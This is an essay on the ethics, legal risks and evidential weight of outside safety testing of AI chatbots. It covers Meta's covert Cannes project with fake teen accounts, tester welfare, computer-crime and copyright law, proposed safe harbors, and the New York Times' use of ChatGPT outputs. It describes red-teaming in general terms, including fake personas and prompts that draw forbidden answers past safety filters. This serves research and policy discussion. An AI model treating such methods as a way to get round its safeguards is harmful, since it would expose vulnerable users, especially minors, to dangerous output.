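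However, testers also deceive the people who run the service, who have set conditions for its use. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI bars unsolicited safety testing and Character.AI prohibits misrepresented personas. A company can fairly complain that a tester accepted those conditions and then ignored them. But if every tester obeyed them, companies would choose who examined their products and when. For a product that millions of children can reach, that seems worse than some testers giving false birthdates. Testers can reduce the harm to the company by identifying their accounts afterwards, so it can remove them from its usage data.

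### Posing as a child or as someone in crisis

Some safeguards operate only on minors' accounts or only after a user discloses a crisis. Testers who truthfully present themselves as healthy adults will never see these safeguards. The Youth AI Safety Institute had to invent teenage users to find that parental alerts failed to arrive.

Software can now play some of these roles. The University of Oxford describes SIM-VAIL, a method that simulates users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis to test how chatbots respond. Simulation spares people from acting out a crisis and makes conversations easier to repeat. But it still involves deception, and a simulated teenager in a live app could trigger the same alerts as a human tester.

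Those alarms can take up people's time. OpenAI has said that human reviewers look at some conversations about harming others and may refer an imminent threat to the police. If 1% of the prompts in a 45,000-prompt test each led to a five-minute review, reviewers would spend 37.5 hours on made-up cases, and real emergencies might have to wait. An emergency call would be worse, because it could send an ambulance or armed police to somebody's door.

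Testers can prevent most of this. The Institute linked its teen accounts to parent accounts it had set up, so an alert would not frighten a real family. Testers should also avoid giving a real school, address or phone number, and have a colleague ready to explain the test if anyone responds. Nobody should test whether a company really calls the emergency services unless both the company and the services have agreed to a drill. Outsiders may therefore have to leave that safeguard untested.

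*Internet research*, the BBC's guidance for its own staff, says deception should be the minimum necessary. In a test of parental alerts, that might mean making one explicit disclosure and waiting an hour, OpenAI's own deadline for an alert. Feigning escalating despair for several hours would be excessive unless the tester wanted to know how well safeguards work in long conversations.

### The Meta contractors who posed as teenagers

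The largest known test of this kind was Meta's secret project to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, which WIRED revealed in June 2026. Hundreds of contractors on the project, called Cannes internally, created accounts with birthdates that made the user under 18, sent prompts and images, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. The project was still active on April 21, 2026, according to *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026).

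WIRED examined one spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds concerned suicide and self-harm, hundreds more eating disorders, and at least 239 (about 6%) involved sex or romance. Others dealt with drugs or contained racial slurs. One prompt was written as if by a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills. The images included knives, nooses and medical pictures.

An internal document from Covalen, the outsourcing firm that ran the project, described it as "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking" that produced data for "model comparison and compliance". Meta defended such testing as industry standard and denied training its own models on the answers. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* notes that the documents WIRED saw don't show what Meta did with the answers.

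None of the three companies had known about the tests. Character.AI said the tests violated its terms of service, and OpenAI said it was looking into them. Google said it had not approved the tests and could not tell from the available information whether they broke its rules. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, reviewed sample prompts and told WIRED that a large, monthslong effort with fake child accounts went beyond what is usually considered the industry standard.

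Some of the contractors also worried about sexual prompts involving minors and whether the replies might include illegal material. The law bans generating sexual images of children, even for a test. One former worker told WIRED, "I've seen a lot of things I wish I hadn't while doing this job."

Covalen's staff had already complained about other work for Meta. An Irish news site's investigation in July 2025 found that they had pretended to be suicidal people or pedophiles to train Meta's Llama model to refuse such requests. The Journal's *Staff at Irish Meta client firm told 400 jobs at risk* reports that workers also complained of cuts to their meal entitlements and wellness breaks. Meta said it required outsourcing firms to provide on-site support, including access to mental health resources.

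Their jobs were also insecure, and it is hard to refuse a disturbing task when your job may disappear. The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike* reports that in spring 2026 Covalen put 720 jobs on Meta projects at risk. A workers' committee said about 400 of those people had no right to redundancy pay, in most cases because they had worked there for less than two years. A union organizer put average pay for AI workers at outsourcing firms at around €32,000. Covalen said it had always favored direct and open engagement with its employees.

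Meta's project differs from campaign groups' tests in its secrecy. Those groups have also used fake teenagers and thousands of prompts, but they publish what they find, so families and companies can act on it. Meta's rivals did not know about its tests, so any dangerous answers the contractors found were probably never reported to the companies that could have fixed them. The project may have made Meta's chatbot safer, but Meta has published no evidence that it did.

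### Whether a rival's motive weakens the evidence

Suppose that Meta now published a report saying that a rival's chatbot often gives teenagers dangerous advice. Readers would suspect its motive, and they can work out how much that suspicion should matter. The strength of a report as evidence depends on this ratio:

*strength* = *P*(report | product often fails) / *P*(report | product rarely fails)

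Suppose a neutral tester would publish an alarming report 90% of the time if a product often fails and 10% of the time if it rarely does. The report is then 9 times as likely if the product often fails, so a reader who started out undecided should now be 90% sure that it does. A rival who picks the worst prompts might publish such a report 95% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. That report is only about 1.6 times as likely if the product often fails, so it would leave the same reader 61% sure.

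A tester's motive affects how much weight a report deserves when readers have to take it on trust. Motive matters much less if a rival releases every prompt and answer, along with the rule for choosing them, because publishing a misleading report is then much harder. If a sound record shows that a product did something at least once, that claim holds whatever the tester hoped to find.

A result that goes against the tester's interest deserves extra trust. If the rival would publish a favorable report 5% of the time when the product often fails and 40% of the time when it rarely fails, such a report should lower the undecided reader's belief in frequent failure from 50% to 11%. This is almost as convincing as a favorable report from the neutral tester, which would lower that belief to 10%.

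Cannes itself has no weight as evidence about ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI, because Meta has not published the results.

### What the work does to testers

Testers have to think up the requests as well as read the answers they provoke. A former Covalen worker told the Irish Examiner (*AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online*) that AI trainers must "think like a predator". In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the work different from content moderation, in which people view harmful material but don't help to create it. Some testers have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and in one set of interviews the more skilled testers felt worse about themselves.

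Lying to a machine may harm the tester. Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. The volunteers showed physical signs of stress, and still showed some when the learner communicated only by text. But this is evidence of stress during a task rather than lasting harm, and testers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their work. The risk probably depends on the topic, the hours worked and how free testers are to stop.

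Pendse and colleagues borrow safeguards from actors, therapists and war photographers. Testers could use a separate computer profile for the persona, talk with colleagues after a session about how it felt, and switch between disturbing and milder topics. They could also note early signs of strain, such as drinking more or sleeping badly. These measures are sensible and take little effort, but the case for them rests on analogy with other professions rather than trials with AI testers.

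Scale AI, which supplies workers to AI developers, told AFP (2025) that it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time and provides an anonymous support hotline. But Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), based on interviews with 113 data labelers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, reports post-traumatic stress, substance dependency and exploitative contracts. The interviews show that serious harm occurs, but not how common it is across the industry.

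Good method can increase the harm, because it requires a second person to score the answers. A second scorer is most needed for the most distressing material. Stanford HAI's *Stanford study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* describes research in which experts often rated chatbot answers differently, with the worst problems in cases of suicide and self-harm. As a compromise, the second person can score a random sample. If two people agree on 90% of 200 answers drawn from 1,200, the margin of error on that figure is only about four percentage points.

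### When an agent acts on other people

An agent may send an email, book a table or spend money before the tester can stop it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer stays on the tester's screen. Under the BBC's guidance, staff should take the "utmost care" not to involve anyone who isn't a subject of the investigation. For an agent, this means the tester should own everything the agent can reach, including the inboxes, the online shop and a prepaid card with a low limit.

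Using a fake shop makes the test less realistic, since the agent might behave differently if it detects that the shop is fake. Researchers have sometimes inconvenienced strangers slightly for the sake of realism, as when employers read résumés from invented applicants. A few unnecessary restaurant bookings, canceled within minutes, might be acceptable for the same reason, but a threatening message to a real person would not be, however useful the result. Agents also work fast enough to turn a small nuisance into a large one, so testers should limit the number of actions and watch the first few runs.

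Testers can often stop before the harmful step. If an agent fills in a stranger's address and asks for permission to send an abusive message, the tester can refuse and still report that the agent prepared the message. But the tester can't claim that the message would have gone out, because a later filter might have blocked it.

### Publishing dangerous answers and private chats

A newspaper that prints a chatbot's suicide advice in full may spread the harm it is reporting. Under IPSO's code, the press should avoid excessive detail about suicide methods, and the same caution makes sense for instructions on weapons or extreme fasting. But readers can't easily judge a redacted answer, and heavy redaction can make a fairly mild one look frightening. Testers could show the full text to an independent doctor or weapons expert and print that person's opinion of how much the answer would help someone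 do harm.

Real users' chats are better evidence of ordinary use than any script, but people tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta contractors had seen personal information in users' conversations with Meta's AI. Meta said it deliberately limits what contractors see and instructs them on how to handle it. An outside tester who collects donated chats should get the donors' consent and remember that a chat may also describe friends or relatives who have not consented.

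Removing names may not be enough, because a job, a town and an unusual illness can together identify someone. The Markup, an American newsroom that investigates technology, tries to remove identifiers it doesn't need. When it does publish personal data, it tries to tell people how to request corrections and when it will delete the data. If a chatbot unexpectedly reveals a stranger's details during a test, the tester can report that this happened without publishing the details.

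### Who pays the tester

Money can affect a test well before the write-up, for instance by making some products or topics more attractive to investigate. Testers should therefore declare their other interests as well as who paid for the report. The table lists some common interests, how each could distort a test, and a check that would help reveal the distortion.

| Interest | Possible distortion | Useful check |
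|---|---|---|
| Money from the tested company | Drops or delays bad results | Ask who could stop publication, and rerun some prompts |
| Money from a rival | Tests only what the rival does well | Run the same prompts on the rival's product |
| A safety product to sell | Makes the problem look common | Ask for separate results for ordinary and hostile prompts |
| A campaign for a new law | Prints only the worst answers | Ask for the number of all attempts |
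| Shares in the company, or a bet against it | Times publication to move the price | Ask for the holdings and the dates of the test |
| A fee from one side in a lawsuit | Picks cases that suit that side | Have the other side's expert rescore the answers |

IPSO's code forbids journalists to trade shares in companies they have recently written about or are about to write about. The Markup bars its journalists from trading shares in companies they cover regularly, and bars its donors from seeing stories before publication. It discloses possible conflicts in the article, where readers will notice them.

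The rule about donors is hard to apply when the company being tested is also a donor, as OpenAI is to Common Sense Media, because testers should in fairness give that company a chance to correct mistakes. Testers can send every company they test the same evidence and questions, and show none of them the draft.

Readers who ignored every tester with an interest in the result would have few tests left. They would also have to ignore the companies' own figures, since the companies have the most to lose. Ignoring a true finding also leaves the failure in the product. Rerunning twenty of the prompts on a fresh account usually takes an afternoon, and someone with the opposite interest will often be glad to do it. If a tester declares an interest but won't release enough of the record for such a check, that refusal is a much better reason for doubt than the interest itself.

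## What legal risks testers run

Testers who pose as teenagers or press a chatbot for dangerous advice usually break rules they accepted when they signed up. The most likely penalty is losing the account. Prosecution is much less likely, though many researchers fear it. Lawsuits are rare too, but some groups that tested social media platforms have been sued, and a lawsuit is far more expensive than a ban. American law matters most because most of the leading companies are American.

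### Losing the account

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. The paper leaves out most details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge whether the suspensions were fair.

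In one reported case, an artist found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem," and the company repeatedly suspended the artist without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds, and the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open another account.

A reporter who has already saved the transcripts may not mind a ban, but an academic may need the account for years of other work. Longpre and his co-authors heard from colleagues that fear of a ban pushes researchers toward milder topics and makes them share findings only with close contacts. This evidence is informal, and it leaves out anyone who gave up on such research. A ban in the middle of a test also means fewer completed attempts, so testers should publish the date of the ban and the number of attempts they had completed by then.

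Company terms still provide many grounds for banning testers. OpenAI's, for example, prohibit unsolicited safety testing. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids users to bypass its safeguards to get harmful output unless the company has authorized it. Midjourney's terms, as Longpre and colleagues quote them, warned anyone who knowingly infringed copyright at the company's expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The warning was aimed at infringers, but it could also apply to testers, who have to generate copies of film stills to show that the tool produces them.

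A company could also sue a tester for breach of contract. It would normally have to show that the breach cost it money, and a few thousand prompts cost a large company very little. Bad publicity can cost it much more, but at least one court has refused to let a company recover that kind of loss through a contract claim.

### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. For years it was unclear whether someone committed this crime by breaking a website's terms of service, for example by entering a false birthdate.

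Christian Sandvig and other researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2016. They wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers to test hiring websites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the Act. The judge dismissed the case because the planned research was not a crime. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling.

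The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had accepted money to look up a license plate in a police database. The Court held 6–3 that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse parts they may enter. The majority worried that the government's reading would criminalize using a false name on social media. The Court did not decide whether a contract can put something off limits or only technical barriers can.

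A tester who types into the ordinary chat window of a valid account is therefore fairly safe from a hacking charge. A tester who has been banned is less safe. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court in California held that breaching terms of use did not by itself break the hacking law, but that Power Ventures had broken it by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. Power Ventures was running a business rather than a test, and the ruling came before *Van Buren*, but a tester who receives such a letter should still talk to a lawyer before opening a new account.

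In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as access solely to test for, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm. A test for racial bias or bad diet advice doesn't easily fit this definition. HackerOne (2025), which connects companies with outside security testers, complained that the policy did not explicitly cover tests for toxic content and other harms unrelated to security. In April 2024 it had asked the department to extend the policy, but by October 2025 the department had not done so.

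Another part of the same policy narrows the gap, because it instructs prosecutors that breaking terms of service is not enough for a charge. It mentions fictional accounts on hiring and housing websites, a standard tool for testing bias. Someone who only invents a user and sends prompts can rely on that part, whatever kind of harm they are testing for. The gap remains for bias tests that also require getting past a technical barrier, which the policy would excuse only for security research.

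The policy is also only an instruction to federal prosecutors. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an analysis by disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, points out that the policy gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it. And it doesn't prevent a company from suing under the Act, although the company would usually have to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

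When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and used ChatGPT's answers as evidence, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims and alleged that the newspaper's research amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit, but other testers could reasonably take the allegation as a warning.

### The copyright ban on breaking digital locks

Testers may also worry about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office.

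In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study whether generative AI was biased or otherwise untrustworthy. The Justice Department wrote in favor of legal protection. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, also supported an exemption, modeled on the existing one for security research. IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI* reports that opponents called the proposal too broad and its evidence "sparse".

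The U.S. Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), but its reasons help testers more than the refusal suggests. It concluded that the obstacle to testing was the companies' control of their own services. A company can suspend an account, limit how much a researcher buys or change the model during a study, and an exemption from section 1201 would prevent none of this. In support, the Office quoted Longpre and colleagues' paper, which the petition's supporters had cited, as saying that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions".

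It also found that the common testing methods described to it did not appear to break the ban at all. The law applies only if a measure effectively controls access to a work and somebody circumvents it. The Office considered three kinds of measure:

| Measure | What testers described doing | Why it did not appear to break section 1201 |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | Opening a new account after a ban, or using an account in ways the terms forbid | Most district courts have held that using valid login details is not circumvention |
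| Limits on the number of requests | Slowing down, or sending requests another way | Such limits don't require a password or similar step to gain access, and slowing down is closer to compliance |
| Safety filters and safety training | Writing prompts that draw out forbidden answers | A nearly endless variety of prompts gets through anyway, and the system doesn't appear to process these differently |

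The Office found that what testers did falls outside section 1201, but that finding would not cover hacking into the login system itself. The Office also stressed that it was not approving of the testers' conduct. It had limited evidence, and a court could disagree.

In its response to the decision, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which was on the side that had asked for this clarification, welcomed the reasoning because testers who use only these methods may now have grounds to dismiss a threat under section 1201 as bogus. It also warned that testers had not received an exemption. For instance, breaking encryption to study bias probably remains illegal, since the security exemption covers only security research. According to disclose.io, even that exemption gives no protection under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

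Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with the problem, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. That seems right, because copyright law was never the main obstacle for somebody who wants to test a chatbot through its app.

A new round is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) describes a notice of October 28, 2026, in which the Office said it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The Office grouped that contested renewal and the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7 to file evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027.

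Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investor newsletter, reports that the exemption for good-faith security research is among those to be renewed. Gayed names six of the ten proposed classes: captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games (two classes) and repair. None of these is for AI research, but one of the other four could be. Without an AI class, people who test AI for bias or harmful advice would have to keep relying on the Copyright Office's 2024 reasoning, probably until the following round ends in 2030.

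### Sexual images of children

A tester's good intentions offer much less protection when a test involves asking a model for certain content. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly requesting it can be illegal even as part of a safety test, especially if the model makes images or video. A company's permission does not make such a request legal.

Under US federal law, possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime. A narrow defense is available to someone who has fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This may help a person who receives an image unexpectedly, but it would not cover a tester who set out to produce one, and a systematic test could easily produce three or more.

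The federal ban covers images and video, so it did not apply to the text and voice role-play that The Wall Street Journal recorded with Meta's chatbots. The Covalen contractors had more reason to worry, because they sent both images and text to products that could reply with either.

To address this, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill in November 2025 that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to test whether models can generate such images. Until then, a developer could often learn of the problem only after somebody had made and shared the images. The proposal gives the testing to people who can store and destroy the material safely, but a newspaper or an ordinary campaign group would have no automatic right to take part.

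In the United States, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill in 2025 to limit the liability of developers who screen their training data for such images. Screening is useful, but it is different from testing a finished product. Outsiders without legal authorization should not run this kind of test. They can still ask a company who tested its image generator, in which country and under what authority.

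### Lawsuits and government pressure

The best-known suits against outside testers came from X, Elon Musk's social media platform, and concerned the platform rather than a chatbot. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023, after the group reported that hate speech was flourishing on the platform. X accused the group of collecting posts in breach of the terms of service and of improperly using another company's login to obtain data. X sought compensation for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

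In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit over the reports and wrote that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. The judge would not let it use a contract claim to recover money lost because advertisers read them. The computer-crime claim failed because X had not shown the kind of loss the law requires. X appealed.

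A similar suit in Texas went differently. In November 2023 the campaign group Media Matters reported that advertisements for large companies had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X. X replied that the group had set up an account to follow only extremists and big brands, then refreshed the page until the pairings appeared. X said nobody else had seen the pairings for IBM, Comcast and Oracle. It accepted that the pairings had occurred but sued for damages over the impression that they were typical, a common complaint about staged tests.

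In August 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss X's suit against Media Matters. The decision let X continue to argue that Media Matters had misled people, but did not establish that it had. A lawsuit can badly hurt a small organization even if the organization eventually wins. Media Matters had laid off about a dozen people that May. The location of the court also matters, because California has a law for quickly ending suits that target speech, while federal courts in Texas do not apply Texas's version.

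Testers can't prevent a suit like this, but they can make it harder for the plaintiff to win by reporting that they set up an account to see whether the event could happen, and how many attempts it took. The plaintiff then has little basis for arguing that readers mistook a rare event for a common one.

Governments have also pressured testers. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, demanded records from Media Matters after its report. In May 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. The Federal Trade Commission made its own demand that month, and a judge blocked it in August.

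In December 2025 the State Department announced that it would bar five Europeans from the United States, including CCDH's head, Imran Ahmed. It accused them of leading efforts to make American platforms censor opinions they opposed. Ahmed is British but lives in the United States as a permanent resident, so he faced arrest and deportation rather than just a refused visa. He sued, and on December 25 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked the government from detaining him. He was still presenting CCDH's research publicly in October 2026.

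The department objected to the group's campaigning on social media, not to its chatbot tests. But the same people do both, so foreign researchers living in the United States now have a reason for caution that a company's promise can't remove.

### What a safe harbor would promise

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments.

The first is a legal safe harbor, in which the company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules. It would waive the terms of service that forbid such research, make no claim under section 1201 and treat the access as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would say publicly that the research had been done in good faith.

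The second is a technical safe harbor, which protects researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers, offer an appeals process that shows how it reaches decisions, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It could not refuse research simply because the results might harm its interests.

In return, researchers would stay within the agreed scope, avoid disrupting the service, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

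How well a safe harbor protects researchers depends largely on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for security research in 2024, but reserved "sole discretion" over that judgment. A promise gives researchers little protection if the company can withdraw it as soon as it dislikes the findings. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear.

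HackerOne published a similar framework in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exceptions to their terms and support researchers if a third party makes a claim. It covers more than security research, which addresses HackerOne's own complaint about the Justice Department's policy. Like the 2024 proposal, it binds only companies that adopt it, and only for systems they control. This could matter for a live product built from several companies' parts, because the model's supplier can still object if only the app maker has adopted the framework.

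Such promises can't directly protect anyone from criminal law. They might help against a hacking charge, since prosecutors would struggle to prove that access was unauthorized when the owner had authorized it in writing. They would not help against a charge involving illegal images.

The 90-day rule is a poor fit for much of the testing that journalists and campaign groups do. Testers who immediately warned parents about a chatbot that harms its own users could lose the protection. A safe harbor for consumer products should therefore exempt such findings from the delay.

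### Whether a safe harbor would shelter attackers

Companies have a serious objection to this, because someone looking for help with a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and their prompts may look exactly like a researcher's. In draft guidance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledges this difficulty for cybersecurity, where research and misuse "may not be easily distinguished" without more context.

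A company can't simply believe everyone who claims to be testing. Suppose its software flags 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to real researchers. If only 5% of the other 9,900 users falsely claim to be researchers, the company will receive 495 false claims and 100 true ones, so only about one claim in six will be true.

Longpre and colleagues convincingly answer the concern that attackers could use the legal safe harbor by claiming to be testers. Protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterward. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the rules would get no protection. Attackers would gain almost nothing from the safe harbor, because the prospect of a contract dispute does not usually deter people who want to build a weapon.

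The technical safe harbor is harder to defend because the company has to decide whether to suspend an account while the suspicious conversation is still going on. Under the proposal, universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and give them API access with keys that make misuse traceable. The approving organization would be responsible for what its researchers did. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts as usual but let an independent body review appeals.

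Advance vetting is safer for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. But it has a large drawback for tests of live products, because the API is not the app that people use, and a company that knows which accounts belong to testers could treat them differently. Vetting also favors people with institutional backing. Appeals let the tester remain an ordinary customer until the company notices something. A dated copy of the test plan, left with someone else before the first prompt, would then be good evidence of honest intent, and most of the 495 false claimants would not have one.

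### What lawmakers have offered

American states have regulated AI developers but done little for testers. Disclose.io examined ten bills from seven states on the most advanced AI systems, as the bills stood in August 2026. Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. These laws require large developers to take steps such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. None of the ten bills makes researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbor.

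The analysis is mainly about people who use AI to look for security holes in other systems. It argues that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will have another reason to block requests that look like hacking, even from authorized testers. It rightly presents this as an inference, since companies were already blocking such requests before the laws existed. It recommends that each bill state that developers don't have to restrict good-faith research on systems the user is authorized to test. A company's lawyers could cite that statement when deciding to allow such research, but it would not stop the company from banning someone who tests the chatbot itself.

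NIST's January 2025 draft recommends a safe harbor for outside safety researchers who act in good faith. NIST has not finalized it, and compliance would be voluntary even if it did. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would prevent states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. The bill contains no protection for security research, and it might stop states from requiring a safe harbor.

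The European Union has gone further, though mostly for testers approved by companies or regulators. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most powerful models to give independent evaluators free access. Companies that sign also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators meet conditions much like those in the 2024 proposal. The code focuses on very large risks such as weapons and loss of control. It probably wouldn't cover a reporter testing diet advice on a consumer account.

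Binding EU law on large online platforms gives qualified researchers a right to certain data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public posts. The right to data covers information on the platform but does not permit anyone to pose as a 13-year-old and question a chatbot.

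## How courts and regulators weigh the findings

A regulator can open an inquiry because a test raises a reasonable question, but it usually needs evidence that a product breaks a rule before ordering a company to change it. A finding of liability requires proof of every part of a legal claim, and in most civil cases the claimant must show that each part is more likely true than not. A test transcript can therefore justify an inquiry without being sufficient to prove a claim at trial.

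### Whether a tester may sue

A plaintiff in an American federal court needs standing, which means having suffered a real injury. A housing tester who never wanted an apartment seems to have lost nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Havens Realty Corporation v. Coleman* (1982). A fair-housing group in Richmond, Virginia, had sent a Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, and a white tester, Kent Willis, to the same landlord. According to their complaint, the landlord told Coleman no apartments were available but told Willis there were vacancies.

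The Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing. In Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman, the Supreme Court held that a lie about availability would itself have injured Coleman, a tester, even if she expected it and had no intention of renting. Willis, the other tester, had been told the truth, so he could not sue as a tester. The fair housing group that employed them could sue if the landlord's conduct had hampered its counseling work and drained its resources.

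Coleman's claim as a tester failed because she had sued more than 180 days after her visit, so the Court did not have to decide whether the test was accurate. The claim that went to trial belonged to Paul Coles, a Black man who was actually looking for an apartment and was told the same lie. The trial court found that the landlord had unlawfully steered people by race, and Coles won damages and an order against the landlord.

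Cole (2022) reports in *A Standoff* that scores of testers have since brought discrimination claims under housing, disability and civil-rights laws. Cole sees a conflict between these claims and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a company's breach of a statute does not give someone standing to sue unless it also causes them concrete harm.

In *Acheson Hotels, LLC v. Laufer* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court had a chance to resolve a split among federal appeals courts. Deborah Laufer, who uses a wheelchair, searched hotel websites for missing information about accessible rooms and filed more than 600 suits in five years. She had no plans to stay at the Maine inn in this case. Three appeals courts had held that she could bring such suits and three that she could not. Laufer dropped her remaining suits after a court sanctioned one of her lawyers, and the Supreme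 Court dismissed the case as moot without resolving the split.

Only Justice Clarence Thomas addressed her standing. He would have ruled against her because the disability law forbids discrimination but, unlike the housing law, creates no right to information. In a 2024 case about an abortion drug, the Court refused to let organizations create standing by spending money to oppose a policy. That ruling makes it harder for a campaign group to sue over a chatbot just because it spent money on testing.

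If a landlord's chatbot falsely told a Black tester that nothing was available, the tester would have a claim very close to Coleman's. A tester who received dangerous diet advice while posing as a 13-year-old would have much more trouble suing, because no comparable federal law gives everyone a right to sound advice from a chatbot. But standing only limits who can sue, so the tester can still give the transcript to an injured customer or a state attorney general, who may be able to use it as evidence.

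### The New York Times and the 20 million chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and showed the court examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles nearly word for word. OpenAI accused the newspaper of manipulating ChatGPT and said it had taken tens of thousands of attempts to get the examples. Even if that is true, the examples are evidence that ChatGPT could reproduce the articles. How often ordinary users received copied articles can still matter, because American courts consider the effect on the market for the original when deciding whether copying was fair use.

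Only OpenAI's records could show how often ChatGPT reproduced New York Times articles in ordinary use. On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business, education and API customers. OpenAI disputed their relevance, but The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that Wang considered them relevant both to whether OpenAI had infringed copyright and to its claim that the Times had manipulated evidence. A company that calls a test unrepresentative may therefore have to produce its records of ordinary use.

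OpenAI had offered to search the logs itself and hand over only the conversations involving the Times and the other plaintiffs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Wang rejected the offer. The plaintiffs would have had to trust OpenAI's search, which could easily miss a copied article if nobody in the conversation named the newspaper.

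Wang refused to reconsider in December. She said OpenAI had still not shown how the order put users' privacy at risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

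Even if a complete search of a sample this size found no copied articles, the rate could still be as high as about one in 6.7 million conversations, or 150 in a billion, under the 3/*n* rule. OpenAI had also added a filter to block copied text, so logs from after that change can't show how often the earlier product copied articles. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the filter, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. She put off deciding whether to sanction the company.

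None of these orders decides whether the Times manipulated ChatGPT. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, November 2026) reports that the litigation was still pending.

### Getty's watermarks

Getty Images, which licenses stock photos, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator that sometimes put distorted copies of Getty's watermarks on its pictures. Both sides accepted that, for its trademark claim, Getty had to prove that each version of the model had produced at least one such picture in the United Kingdom. Stability did not argue that a handful would be too few to matter, so Getty did not have to prove how often the watermarks appeared. But the picture had to have reached a real user, not just Getty's own team.

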